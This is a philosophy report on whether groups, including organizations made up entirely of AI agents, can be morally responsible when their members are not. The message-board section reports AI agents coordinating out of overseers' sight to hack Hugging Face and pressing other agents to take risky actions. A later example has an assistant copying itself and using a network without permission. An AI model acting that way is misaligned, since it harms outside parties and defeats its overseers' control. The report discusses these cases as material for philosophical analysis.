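# Can a Group Be Morally Responsible if None of Its Members Can Be?

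## What would it mean for a group to be responsible when its members are not?

Collective moral responsibility is the idea that a group, such as a company, a state or a church, can deserve blame or praise for what it did, beyond any that its members deserve. People often talk as if this were true. For example, they blame Volkswagen for breaking emissions laws, and they do not always mean particular managers. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk is literally true. Max Weber rejected it in 1914 because he thought groups cannot think or form intentions, and H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) recounts. David Cooper answered in 1968 that a club or a nation survives changes in its membership, so a statement about the club does not reduce to statements about particular people.

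Christian List and Philip Pettit are among the best-known recent defenders of the idea. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) treats some organized collectives as group agents, meaning that they have beliefs and goals of their own and act on them. A company can be a group agent, unlike the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at noon.

Most of this debate concerns groups of adult humans, who can tell right from wrong. An organization made up entirely of AI agents (programs that pursue goals and act with little human direction) may have no members who can. If so, could the organization still be to blame for anything?

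Nearly everyone accepts that a group can be responsible in the thin sense that each member is responsible for a share. The contested notion is non-distributive responsibility, where the group is to blame but it does not follow that any member is. In 1970, Joel Feinberg distinguished this from three other arrangements, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes. In one of them, a whole group is penalized for the fault of a few, as when the US Navy cancels shore leave for an entire crew because several sailors misbehaved. That arrangement requires at least one guilty member. If no member can be guilty of anything and the group is to blame at all, its blame must be non-distributive.

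### Blame, causation and liability

The word "responsible" has several senses, and in the cases that matter here they do not always apply together. In one sense, being responsible for something means having caused it, which is different from being to blame for it. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human bears much responsibility, but List points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that it does not follow that the hurricane is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person may well not be to blame for the explosion.

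Legal liability is also distinct from moral responsibility. Under strict liability, which List says applies in the food industry, an owner or operator has to pay for a harm even if nobody can show fault, negligence or intention. Parents can be liable for what their young children do. In comments that List reproduces, a referee adds that courts judge negligence by an objective standard, so an AI system that could not respond to moral reasons at all might still be legally responsible. A judgment against an all-AI company would therefore not settle whether the company deserved blame.

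The law can also assign less responsibility than seems deserved. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Many legal systems now recognize corporate civil liability and even criminal liability. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes the legal agency of collectives from their moral agency for this sort of reason, and treats moral agency as more contentious. Its main example is the debate over whether the German people could bear responsibility for the atrocities of the Second World War.

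Responsibility can also be forward-looking. A government may have a responsibility to clean up a river it never polluted. From here on, this report uses "morally responsible" in the backward-looking sense. An agent is morally responsible when it deserves blame or praise for something it did, whether or not blaming it would do any good.

### The conditions for blame

Pettit uses the phrase "fit to be held responsible" for the sort of thing it makes sense to blame, which a hurricane is not. Being fit in this sense does not require guilt. An adult who has done nothing wrong all day is still fit to be held responsible, but has nothing to answer for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* likewise treats responsible agency and responsibility for a past action as separate topics.

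List and Pettit's 2011 book gives three conditions, which Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, quotes by name:

- **Normative significance.** The agent faces a choice that matters morally, because at least one option would be good or bad, right or wrong.
- **Judgmental capacity.** The agent understands enough, and can get hold of enough evidence, to judge those options morally.
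- **Relevant control.** It is up to the agent which option it takes.

Piovarchy applies the listed conditions to Volkswagen. The company's choice was morally significant because higher emissions harm other people. It understood that harm and knew the law. It could have complied, and nobody forced it to break the law. By these conditions, Volkswagen is to blame.

List's 2021 version words the conditions slightly differently, as moral agency, knowledge and control. Moral agency is the capacity to judge one's choices as right or wrong and to respond appropriately to that judgment. Many animals pursue goals intelligently, but List excludes them because they cannot make moral judgments. Knowledge is having the information needed for such a judgment, or reasonable access to it. The later version splits the earlier condition of judgmental capacity in two and adds that the agent must be able to act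 on its moral judgments. It no longer lists the requirement of a morally significant choice separately, presumably because that requirement describes the situation more than the agent.

List assumes, for the sake of argument, that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient. Piovarchy doubts that they are necessary. He imagines a company whose founders wrote its constitution so that environmental reasons are inadmissible in its decisions. The company then poisons a village's water. Under the three conditions it seems to escape blame, since it had no way to weigh the environmental reason against doing so. Piovarchy finds this hard to accept because the company's inability to consider such reasons seems to be exactly what it should be blamed for. He concludes that a group is to blame when its action reflects an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason, even if the group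 could not have judged better. He admits that some readers will not share the intuition and that some will want to blame the founders instead. If he is right, a group needs less moral understanding than List and Pettit require, which improves the prospects for blaming an all-AI organization. The three conditions remain the more common starting point.

### Excused members and exempt members

Someone can fail to be blameworthy in two quite different ways. The classic source is Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), on what he called reactive attitudes, the resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings with which people respond to how others treat them. Strawson divided pleas against resentment into two groups. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" concern the act, so one can still demand goodwill from the man and could resent him on another occasion. "He's only a child" concerns the agent,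 and is a reason for the injured party to drop that demand, at least for now, and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing the other as someone to manage, treat or train.

Gary Watson later introduced the terms philosophers now use for these two kinds of plea. A person is excused if the plea is about the act, as when a nurse injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the vial. A person is exempt if the plea is about the person, as when a two-year-old empties the same vial into someone's tea. The terms fit List's conditions fairly well, since someone who lacks information or control on one occasion is usually excused, while someone who lacks moral agency is exempt.

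The cases that made philosophers take group responsibility seriously mostly involve members like the nurse. List's 2019 chapter describes collectives in which most or even all members acted reasonably given their circumstances, but their combined actions did great harm. List supposes, for the sake of argument, that this was true of the ferry company. Its officers and managers would then be blameless for the sinking, but they could still tell right from wrong, and any of them could have asked at a meeting whether it was acceptable to sail like that.

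Anyone who blames the ferry company has to explain how it can have a fault that is not the sum of its staff's faults. There is little doubt that the company had access to moral judgment, because it employed people who had it. When all of a company's members are exempt, anyone who blames it has to explain where its moral judgment comes from. However, such a company is less exposed to the standard objection that a group's responsibility must reduce to that of its members. List raises this objection about members who are themselves fit to be held responsible. If no member is fit, there is no member responsibility for the group's to reduce to, so the sceptic has to argue that there is no responsibility anywhere.

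### Inherited and organizational capacities

A choir can sing in Latin only because its singers can, so this is an inherited capacity, one the group has only because its members have it. The choir can also sing a four-part chord, which no single singer can do. This is an organizational capacity, meaning that it comes from how the parts are arranged, whether or not any part has it alone. Neither label settles how much the members matter, since even the chord requires singers who can each hold a note.

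One tradition holds that a group inherits all its mental capacities, including moral judgment, from its members. David Sosa, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on collective minds, holds that a group has a mind "only in a derivative sense", as a construct out of its members' minds. When a hospital's ethics committee concludes that a trial would be wrong, for example, it is natural to think that the hospital can reach this verdict because the people on the committee can.

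Pettit argues that groups can make moral judgments of their own. In a footnote, List considers a referee's suggestion that an organization may be responsive to moral reasons only because some of its members are. List replies that it matters only whether the organization as a whole responds to such reasons, however it does so, and that different mechanisms could arguably make this possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a capacity is inferior because of its origin. It helps less when the members are exempt from responsibility, because it does not show that any arrangement of such members would produce the capacity.

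If a group can only inherit moral judgment from its members, then a group of agents who are exempt from moral responsibility is itself exempt, however well it is designed. But if the way the group is organized can supply that judgment, whether it is exempt depends on its design.

### A delivery firm

Suppose three AI agents run a delivery firm. One judges risk, one cost and one legality. None of them decides alone. A fixed rule combines their answers, and the firm adopts a proposed change when the risk is within a set limit, the change saves money and the law allows it. People founded the firm and own it, but they take no part in its decisions.

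One day the firm considers a proposal to stop checking each van's brakes before it leaves the depot. The risk agent's estimate is just under the limit, the cost agent finds a saving, and the legality agent finds no law that requires the check. The proposal passes under the rule, and the checks stop. Some weeks later a van's brakes fail on a hill and several people end up in hospital. No human chose to stop the checks or foresaw that the firm would stop them.

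Three human analysts in the same positions might each have an excuse, because the risk analyst kept to the limit, the cost analyst only did the sums, and the lawyer answered the question that came up. But any of them could have said that this was no way to treat people on the road. We assume the AI agents could not, because each of them is exempt. In that case, the second of List and Pettit's conditions is the one the firm is least likely to meet. The choice plainly mattered morally, and there is at least a case that the firm controlled it. Yet no agent in the firm considered whether it was wrong to put strangers at that risk for that saving, and the rule, as it stands, only checks the answers to three other questions. A better rule or a fourth agent might change that. Later sections change one feature of the firm at a time, to show which changes affect the verdict. Who should answer for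 the injuries if the firm cannot is a separate question.

The three agents are exempt by stipulation, but whether real AI agents are exempt is disputed. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that an AI system could have the capacities of a moral agent if its functional organization were complex enough. The other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. The paper rejects the terms of this debate and treats moral standing as something people confer within their practices, not as a property a system has or lacks.

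In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) doubts that large language models, the text-generating systems on which many AI agents run, can be responsible. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent that owns its actions as commitments, whereas a language model maps inputs to probabilities and then samples an output, and random sampling is not choice. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity with no inner experience could act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and so could be morally responsible. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, holds that an AI system can be accountable if its commitment to the relevant norms is strong enough, and offers conditions that researchers could test for. List wrote in 2021 that existing systems fell short, but saw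 no barrier in principle.

Semler's argument concerns what is possible, so one can accept it and still think that the agents in use today are exempt from responsibility. Someone who thinks they are not exempt should see the delivery firm, with such agents in it, as an ordinary company with unusual staff. The question about groups is conditional, so it doesn't depend on whether the agents are in fact exempt. It is whether the firm can be fit to be held responsible if the three agents are not fit to be held responsible for anything.

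## Can a group be to blame when no member is?

The delivery firm can be to blame for the brake failure only if a group can be to blame when nobody in it is. Philosophers defended that possibility long before anyone considered staffing a firm with AI agents. Their examples involve ordinary people in clubs, committees and shipping companies, and two of the earliest date from 1968.

They were arguing against a view that Lewis had put bluntly twenty years before. Lewis was especially certain that nobody can be responsible for another person's conduct, and he held that responsibility belongs essentially to the individual. Only the second claim rules out non-distributive responsibility, because it means that only individuals can be responsible. The first is compatible with it, since the company is responsible only for what it did.

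In a 1968 paper, reprinted in 1970, Feinberg used a train robbery as an example of a fault that might belong to a group but to none of its members. Jesse James, alone and armed, holds up a carriage full of passengers. If they all rushed him, he might shoot one or two before the rest overpowered him, but nobody moves. No passenger is at fault, because only a hero would have gone first and people do not deserve blame for failing to be heroes. Feinberg left open whether the carriage as a whole is at fault. On List and Pettit's account it cannot be, since a carriage of strangers has no beliefs or goals of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues similarly about a case of Virginia Held's, in which three passers-by fail to organize themselves to help a man trapped in a collapsed building. It holds that any blame divides entirely among the three people.

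Cooper was more confident. He saw that his point about changing membership did not settle the matter, because facts about particular people might still together make their club blameworthy. He was willing to grant that they do, but replied that those facts need not include any individual's being to blame. He thought that a group's blame is sometimes like the age of a stamp collection, which is old because each of its stamps is old, and sometimes like the taste of a stew, which can be delicious although none of its ingredients is delicious alone.

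Cooper's example is a tennis club that has to close. Someone who knew it well blames the club but refuses to blame any of the members. The committee tried hard, and people paid their subscriptions promptly and came to the social evenings until these became too dismal to bear, but the club had no team spirit. Cooper's explanation is that people judge clubs and members by different standards. Most clubs with decent courts and enough money stay open, so this one fell below what people expect of a club, even though its members all did what people expect of them.

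This account describes well how people talk, but it is doubtful that they are talking about moral blame. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, reports R. S. Downie's objection that moral blame requires a faulty decision, which only individuals make. The tennis club certainly made no such decision, and Cooper even accepts that it may have been unable to avoid closing. He concludes that blame does not require the ability to do otherwise, and compares the club to an unskilled driver who could not have avoided a crash that most drivers would have avoided. Anyone who accepts List's condition of control will conclude instead that the club is not to blame.

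Smiley adds that the habit of blaming groups does not prove that groups are agents. People might be mistaken, or might find the idea a useful myth. Someone who claims to blame a club may really be blaming its leading figures, or every member. Peter French tried to give a stronger argument by pointing to predicates that can be true only of groups, such as "disbanded". No single member can disband, but a group can do so without making any moral judgment. Smiley proposes basing collective responsibility on a group's ability to produce bad things and be blamed for them, rather than on intention. It would then matter much less whether the members of an all-AI firm can judge morally, but only because Smiley has changed what responsibility requires.

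### Pettit's voting table

Cooper's example lacks a decision that belongs to the group and not to its members. Pettit found that counting votes can produce one. Three people, A, B and C, have to judge whether each of three propositions, P, Q and R, is true, and whether all three are.

| | P | Q | R | P and Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
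| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent. A rejects P and so also rejects "P and Q and R", and the same goes for B with Q and C with R. But the majority verdicts are inconsistent, because P, Q and R each pass by two votes to one, while the conjunction fails by three votes to none. A group that adopted every majority verdict would hold that P, Q and R are each true and also that they are not all true.

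The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed the same thing in courts with several judges. Pettit generalized it and called it the discursive dilemma. Everyone can reject the conclusion only if there are at least three premises. With only two, fewer than half of the members reject each premise, so at least one member must accept both.

A group that has to act cannot leave its views in this state. It could vote only on the conjunction and reject it, as all its members do. But then it could not say which of P, Q and R it doubts, because a majority accepts each one. Or it could vote on P, Q and R separately and accept whatever follows from the results. It would then accept "P and Q and R", which A, B and C all reject. Pettit thinks that groups with lasting purposes are under pressure to use the second procedure, because they settle questions one at a time, sometimes months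 apart, and other people hold them to what they have already said. A company that has announced P in March, Q in May and R in July will find it hard to deny in September that all three are true, even if nobody on the board believes that they all are.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can avoid this trouble while meeting four conditions, if a group of two or more people has to judge two independent propositions and their conjunction. The rule has to work whatever views the members hold, as long as each member's views are consistent. It has to count all members equally. It has to treat all propositions alike, so that the group's verdict on each depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. Finally, the group's verdicts have to be complete and consistent, so the group takes one side or the other on every proposition before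 it and accepts whatever follows.

To prove this for three people, let A accept both P and Q, B accept only P, and C accept only Q. Then P, Q, and "P and Q are not both true" each get two votes, the last from B and C. A rule that counts people equally and treats propositions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group denies P and denies Q, but rejecting the third statement commits it to both being true.

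So a group has to give up one of the conditions. Letting one person decide everything gives up equality, and requiring unanimity leaves the group with no view on many questions. Voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion gives up the requirement to treat all propositions alike, and can lead the group to a view that none of its members holds. The group's view of the conjunction still depends entirely on its members' views, but on their views of the premises.

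The theorem is about consistency, not blame. A conclusion about blame requires a case where a group does wrong by acting on such a view and its members have done nothing wrong.

### The tenure committee

David Copp offered a case of this kind to support what he calls the collective moral autonomy thesis. According to the thesis, a group can have a duty, or be to blame, even if no member has a related duty or is to blame.

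Suppose a university gives tenure, a permanent post, only to lecturers who are excellent in research, teaching and service. Three professors vote on each criterion separately, and a lecturer who wins a majority on all three gets tenure. Professor A thinks a lecturer's research falls short, B the teaching, and C the service. The lecturer passes each criterion by two votes to one and gets tenure, although all three professors think the lecturer shouldn't. Suppose they are right, and the decision is unfair to a better candidate who loses the post. Each professor voted honestly on the evidence, as the rules required. If someone is to blame for the unfairness, it seems to be the committee.

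Kirk Ludwig replied in 2007 that cases like this give us no reason to believe in group agents, because we can make sense of our judgments about the committee by talking about its members. An individualist can develop this reply into a dilemma. If the professors could see where the votes were heading, any of them could have stopped the meeting to say that they were about to do something none of them wanted, so they share the blame for keeping quiet. If they could not see it, because the ballots were secret and nobody discussed them, the result looks like bad luck, and it is not obvious that the committee deserves any blame either.

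The best answer is that, even with secret ballots, the committee had information that no professor had. Each professor knew only of their own vote against the lecturer. Together, the three ballots show that every professor rejected the lecturer on some heading and so opposed tenure. But the procedure only adds up the votes under each heading. A procedure that also compared the ballots, and sent the file back when all three professors opposed the result, would have caught the mistake. The fault is in how the committee handles its information, and no professor need be to blame for it.

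Ludwig's side can still ask who wrote the procedure. That might be someone who retired decades ago and had a good reason for separate votes, such as stopping professors from rejecting a candidate for reasons they would rather not state. If so, it's hard to name an individual who deserves blame, though one can still insist that nobody does. Copp answered Ludwig and another critic, Seumas Miller, in a 2012 reply also titled *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis*. Botting's *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (2011) defends a modest version of Copp's position, on which a group can have moral properties of its own and we can keep our ordinary judgments about individual responsibility and the individualist's way of explaining social facts. Ludwig grants in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) that it is not obvious that a group's responsibility entails anything about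 its members'.

Frank Hindriks raised a different objection in 2009. He argued that defenders of such cases pay too little attention to how well the members assessed their reasons. The tenure case supports this. If tenure was the wrong decision, the lecturer must have fallen short under at least one heading. If it was research, then B and C, who both called the research excellent, were mistaken. They were right to oppose tenure, but for a bad reason, and only A judged everything correctly. Whenever a committee of this kind wrongly grants tenure, a majority must have misjudged at least one heading. The story misleadingly suggests that the professors all saw the truth and the committee missed it.

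However, B and C may not be at fault for their mistake. They may have read the lecturer's work with care, consulted outside experts and still got it wrong. Hindriks is right that the defender has to add this to the story rather than assume it. Once it is added, the professors have an excuse. The committee doesn't automatically get the same excuse, because it also had the three ballots and never compared them. How much blame it deserves for that is debatable. I don't think a small committee with a sensible-looking rule deserves much, but the same neglect is more serious in a company that runs passenger ships.

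### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The officer in charge of loading thought he had seen the assistant boatswain on his way to the doors, and went up to the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light for them. The company's standing orders required him to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless someone told him otherwise, and nobody did. Captains in the fleet had asked for a warning light before, and the managers had turned them down.

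The official inquiry called the company's poor safety standards a "disease of sloppiness", but a manslaughter trial of the company and seven individuals collapsed in 1990. At the time, an English court could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its directing mind was also guilty, and the prosecution could not show that anyone was. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that courts can consider how senior management ran an organization's activities without first finding a particular manager guilty. The trial therefore collapsed more because of an old legal rule than because of what anyone deserved.

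Pettit uses the ferry to support the main claim of his *Responsibility Incorporated*, that members may have excuses that the company lacks. The captain can say he had no report of a problem, and the loading officer can say he thought the man was coming. The company cannot say it had no way of knowing, because it had written the standing orders and received the requests for a light.

But the inquiry blamed several people by name and suspended the certificates of the captain and the loading officer. The managers' refusal of the warning light is also hard to excuse. List's supposition that everyone acted reasonably should therefore not be taken as a description of what happened. The ferry case doesn't show that a company can be at fault when nobody in it is, but it does support the weaker claim that a company's fault can be greater than the combined faults of its staff.

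An individualist can go further and deny that there is any extra fault to explain. People who act as part of an organization can do far more harm than they could alone, so they ought to take far more care. A person crossing a lake in a rowing boat can reasonably ignore a fault that causes an accident once in 100,000 trips. A company whose ships make 20,000 crossings a year should expect that accident about once every five years, so whoever decides on its equipment should not ignore the fault. Those with the authority to write an organization's procedures also have a duty to write ones that catch other people's mistakes. By this standard, the managers who refused the light are clearly to blame, and the people who let the standing orders remain in force may be too. This standard also puts the blame on people who can change things rather than on the deckhand, who could not. If people blame only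 "the company", each manager may leave it to someone else to fix the problems.

This is the strongest of the individualist replies, and I think it accounts for most real disasters, including much of this one. The best answer is that the standard can only rise so far. Suppose three departments in a shipping company each run their own check on the doors. Over several years, each department drops its check to save time. Each knows about the other two checks and has no reason to think they will be dropped. Eventually nobody checks the doors. The individualist can say that someone should have kept track of the checks or appointed a person to do so. But if the company had every reason to think its system was sound, each new duty starts to look invented after the accident so that someone will have broken it, and a standard raised in this way doesn't measure how careful anyone was.

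The individualist may accept this and say that nobody is to blame. That seems too quick if the company had records of all three changes and never compared them. In that case its position is similar to the tenure committee's, though much more was at stake. Blaming the company also does not mean blaming the deckhand. A fine may still cost the deckhand a bonus, but that is an objection to the penalty, not to blaming the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the main concerns of recent work whether, and how, any of the blame should pass to members.

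### Members with excuses

A group can probably be to blame when no member is, although this happens less often than Pettit's and Copp's examples suggest. At least the arithmetic also applies to the delivery firm. Three AI agents could fill in Pettit's table just as three professors could, and their firm could then act on a conclusion that every one of them rejects.

But the members in all these cases are excused rather than exempt. B and C are excused because they read the lecturer's work carefully, and their care would not matter if they could not understand what fairness to a candidate requires.

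Pettit's wording can make this difference easy to miss. The summary of *Responsibility Incorporated* describes members with excuses as not fully fit to be held responsible. There, "fit" concerns their part in a particular deed. Here, it concerns a person's general capacities, so the ferry's captain was fit throughout, even if he had an excuse for that night.

The groups' decisions relied on the same capacities. The committee's rule combined three people's judgments of merit, and any of the three could have objected that the rule was unfair. Some of the ferry company's captains wrote to it about their worries over the doors, so if the company ignored a moral consideration, people inside it had understood and raised it. The delivery firm's agents are exempt, so they supply no moral judgments for the firm to combine or ignore. The tenure committee and ferry cases are evidence that a group's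 blame need not fall on its members, but both groups had members fit for blame, so neither case can show that a group without such members could be to blame.

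## When do many AI agents make up one agent?

The tenure committee and the ferry company each made decisions, so people had something to blame other than the members. Motorway traffic makes no decisions, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a crash in addition to blaming the drivers. If the delivery firm's three AI agents are more like the traffic than the committee, the firm cannot be to blame for anything.

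List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent needs states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that specify how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It also has to be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A cat hunting a mouse does too, so an agent in this sense need not be a moral agent. The conditions don't mention brains, and List thinks electronic or social "hardware" can meet them, just as biological hardware can.

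List argues that if we cannot explain what a group does without crediting it with beliefs and goals, we have reason to think it really has them, just as the need for gravity in physics is a reason to think that gravity is real. This is a reply to sceptics who say that a company's beliefs and goals are really its managers'. Economists, for example, predict what firms will do by treating each firm as a single agent that wants profit, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The reason is provisional, because a better theory might do without group beliefs and goals. It also covers only some groups: workers on strike act together and may share an aim, but List thinks that only the individual workers are agents.

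The philosopher Velasquez would not accept this. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* recounts his view that only conscious minds literally have intentions, and that people who speak of a company's intentions are treating it as if it had some. On that view, Volkswagen is no more an agent than the delivery firm is. The role of consciousness is a separate dispute from whether useful prediction is enough for agency. Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one, but List takes successful prediction only as evidence that the thing has the states agency requires.

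### Firms, crowds and markets

People can achieve something together without forming an agent. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water. There may be no answer to what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan those particular people would have come up with. For a company, there usually is an answer, because it has goals that outlast any one situation and procedures for pursuing them when circumstances change, and these survive changes of staff. Pettit calls this capacity purposive flexibility.

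A group agent also needs what Pettit calls a voice, some source that settles what the group believes and intends, so that its members know how to act in its name. A single spokesperson or a procedure can supply it. Majority voting alone is not enough, because it can produce the inconsistencies in Pettit's table, but members can check each new vote against the earlier ones and decide which to give up if they clash. The voice creates the group's attitudes rather than reporting ones it already had. So a company that announces that it intends to pay its suppliers within thirty days cannot say later that it was mistaken about its intention, as a person might. Pettit thinks this is part of what allows groups to make commitments.

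Nobody speaks for a market, so a buyer of wheat can't complain that the market promised last week's price. A market does respond to circumstances, as when a drought raises the price of wheat, but the aims of the buyers and sellers seem enough to explain the rise.

One of Pettit's requirements may not carry over to AI agents. He thinks humans form a group agent only if they knowingly go along with their roles, even if unwillingly, like workers who would otherwise starve. But he accepts that ant colonies and beehives are agents, although the insects follow more or less mechanical programs and don't knowingly go along with anything. The requirement comes from what humans are like, so an all-AI firm might be a group agent without meeting it.

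He also accepts that an animal is an agent made of cells that are not agents, so a whole can be an agent even if none of its parts are. Some theorists cited in the typology think that agency requires the self-maintaining organization of a living thing, and that current language models are therefore not agents at all. They may well say the same about the delivery firm, but they would need to show this about the firm itself, not just about its parts.

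### A causal test

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a mathematical test for when several agents amount to one. The test starts with a detailed causal model of the members and their surroundings. The model contains variables, such as a member's action or the state of a road, and a rule for how each variable gets its value. For an action, this rule is the member's policy. A member is an agent with a certain goal if its policy would always serve that goal as well as possible, however the other rules in the model changed, and if it would behave differently under at least some of those changes. Without the second condition, even a stone would count as an agent, because it does as well as possible by a goal that ranks all outcomes equally.

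The next step is to write a simpler model in which one decision-maker represents several members, along with two translations from the detailed model to the simpler one. One translates outcomes, and the other translates interventions, which are changes an experimenter could make to the rules.

There are then two ways to predict what an intervention will do. One can make it in the detailed model, work out the result and translate that. Or one can translate the intervention first and work out the result in the simple model. If *y* is the intervention, τ translates outcomes and ω translates interventions, the test requires that

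P(τ(outcome) after *y*) = P\*(outcome after ω(*y*)),

where P gives probabilities in the detailed model and P\* in the simple one. If this holds for every intervention that the translation covers, the simple model is a faithful summary of the detailed one. If its single decision-maker also counts as an agent, then the members it stands for make up a collective agent.

The simplest example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither has the goal of getting the reward, because the actor's goal is a high prediction from the critic and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction.

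Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.9 and action B does so with probability 0.2. A reward follows with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 for A and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for B, so the actor chooses A, as would a single agent that wanted the reward. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.17 for A and 0.66 for B, and both the actor and the single agent switch to B. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor's choice matches the single agent's whatever the probabilities are. The actor and critic together are therefore an agent with a goal that neither of them has.

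How a group is organized can make it more or less like an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted its median vote, this method cut the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the method's error was 9% higher than under that assumption. Only the voting rule differed. The second result is a little misleading, though, because on any one occasion the country did exactly what one person wanted, and it looked unlike an agent because that person kept changing.

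Jørgensen and colleagues' test covers only what a group does, so a group could pass it even if it had no way to make statements as a group that others could hold it to. They do not claim that agency consists only of goal-directed behaviour.

### The message board

In the summer of 2026, a large number of AI agents at OpenAI organized themselves without being asked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The three investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety lab Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

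In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) uses their findings to ask what sort of thing the agents had formed. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents developed conventions for identifying themselves, passing on files and claiming shared resources. They used "HOLD" and "STOP" to tell others to pause or end an operation, "VETO" to block one, and "owner" for the agent in charge of a resource or task. Some agents became coordinators. One handed its accumulated work to a successor, which assigned many tasks but was not the attack's main coordinator.

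Some agents also risked crashing for the sake of the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that might crash them. One such agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", and then tried to delay. Another agent told it to "please honor commit", and it decided to go ahead. Grinbaum warns that an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its behaviour. Still, agents could now cite the rules they had made together as reasons for one another to act.

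Grinbaum calls the resulting social order "the Board". It outlasted individual agents and had different roles, but Grinbaum thinks it was neither a corporate agent nor a collective that anyone could hold responsible. Its membership kept changing and its boundaries were porous. It had no unified decision-making procedure, and no institution existed for holding it to account.

Some of these reasons are better than others. Changing membership is no obstacle, since clubs and companies survive it. The lack of an institution seems to be a fact about those outside the group, and a pirate crew beyond the reach of every court can still deserve blame. Grinbaum would disagree, because he thinks responsibility belongs to practices of judging and settling conflicts and is not a capability that systems gain by becoming complex enough. But the lack of a decision procedure is a serious problem on almost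 any view. If two coordinators had given conflicting orders, nothing would have settled which of them spoke for the Board. The agents that carried out the attack may have come closer to being one agent, since they at least had a common target. Whether they did depends on whether treating them as a single attacker would have predicted how they responded to obstacles and setbacks.

The title of Grinbaum's paper refers to Mount Hermon, where two hundred fallen angels swear an oath in the ancient *Book of the Watchers*. Grinbaum expects people to retell the story of the agents as if it had a similar founding scene, although the investigators found none. The first message on the main board was a request for help. The lack of such a scene bears on a puzzle that *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) raises for Pettit. On Pettit's account, a set of people becomes a group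 agent by undertaking to reason together. But to undertake something is already to act, so it seems that they must be an agent before they can become one. The message board suggests a way out, because its conventions built up as one agent after another copied them, and a decision procedure could presumably arise in the same way.

### Copies of one model

Unlike two employees, who are always separate people, two AI agents can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen since they started. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. Other companies' models join in, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Are the assistant and its copies one agent or eighteen?

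One could count by authority instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which do part of a task and often disappear afterwards, from copies that persist and do work of their own. It treats an AI agent and all the agents that get their authority from it as one "collection". This helps to find the person in charge, but it does not show that the collection is an agent, because people who work under the same authority can want quite different things. Arbel and colleagues look for stable units with coherent goals, whatever they consist of. This approach fits List's conditions better.

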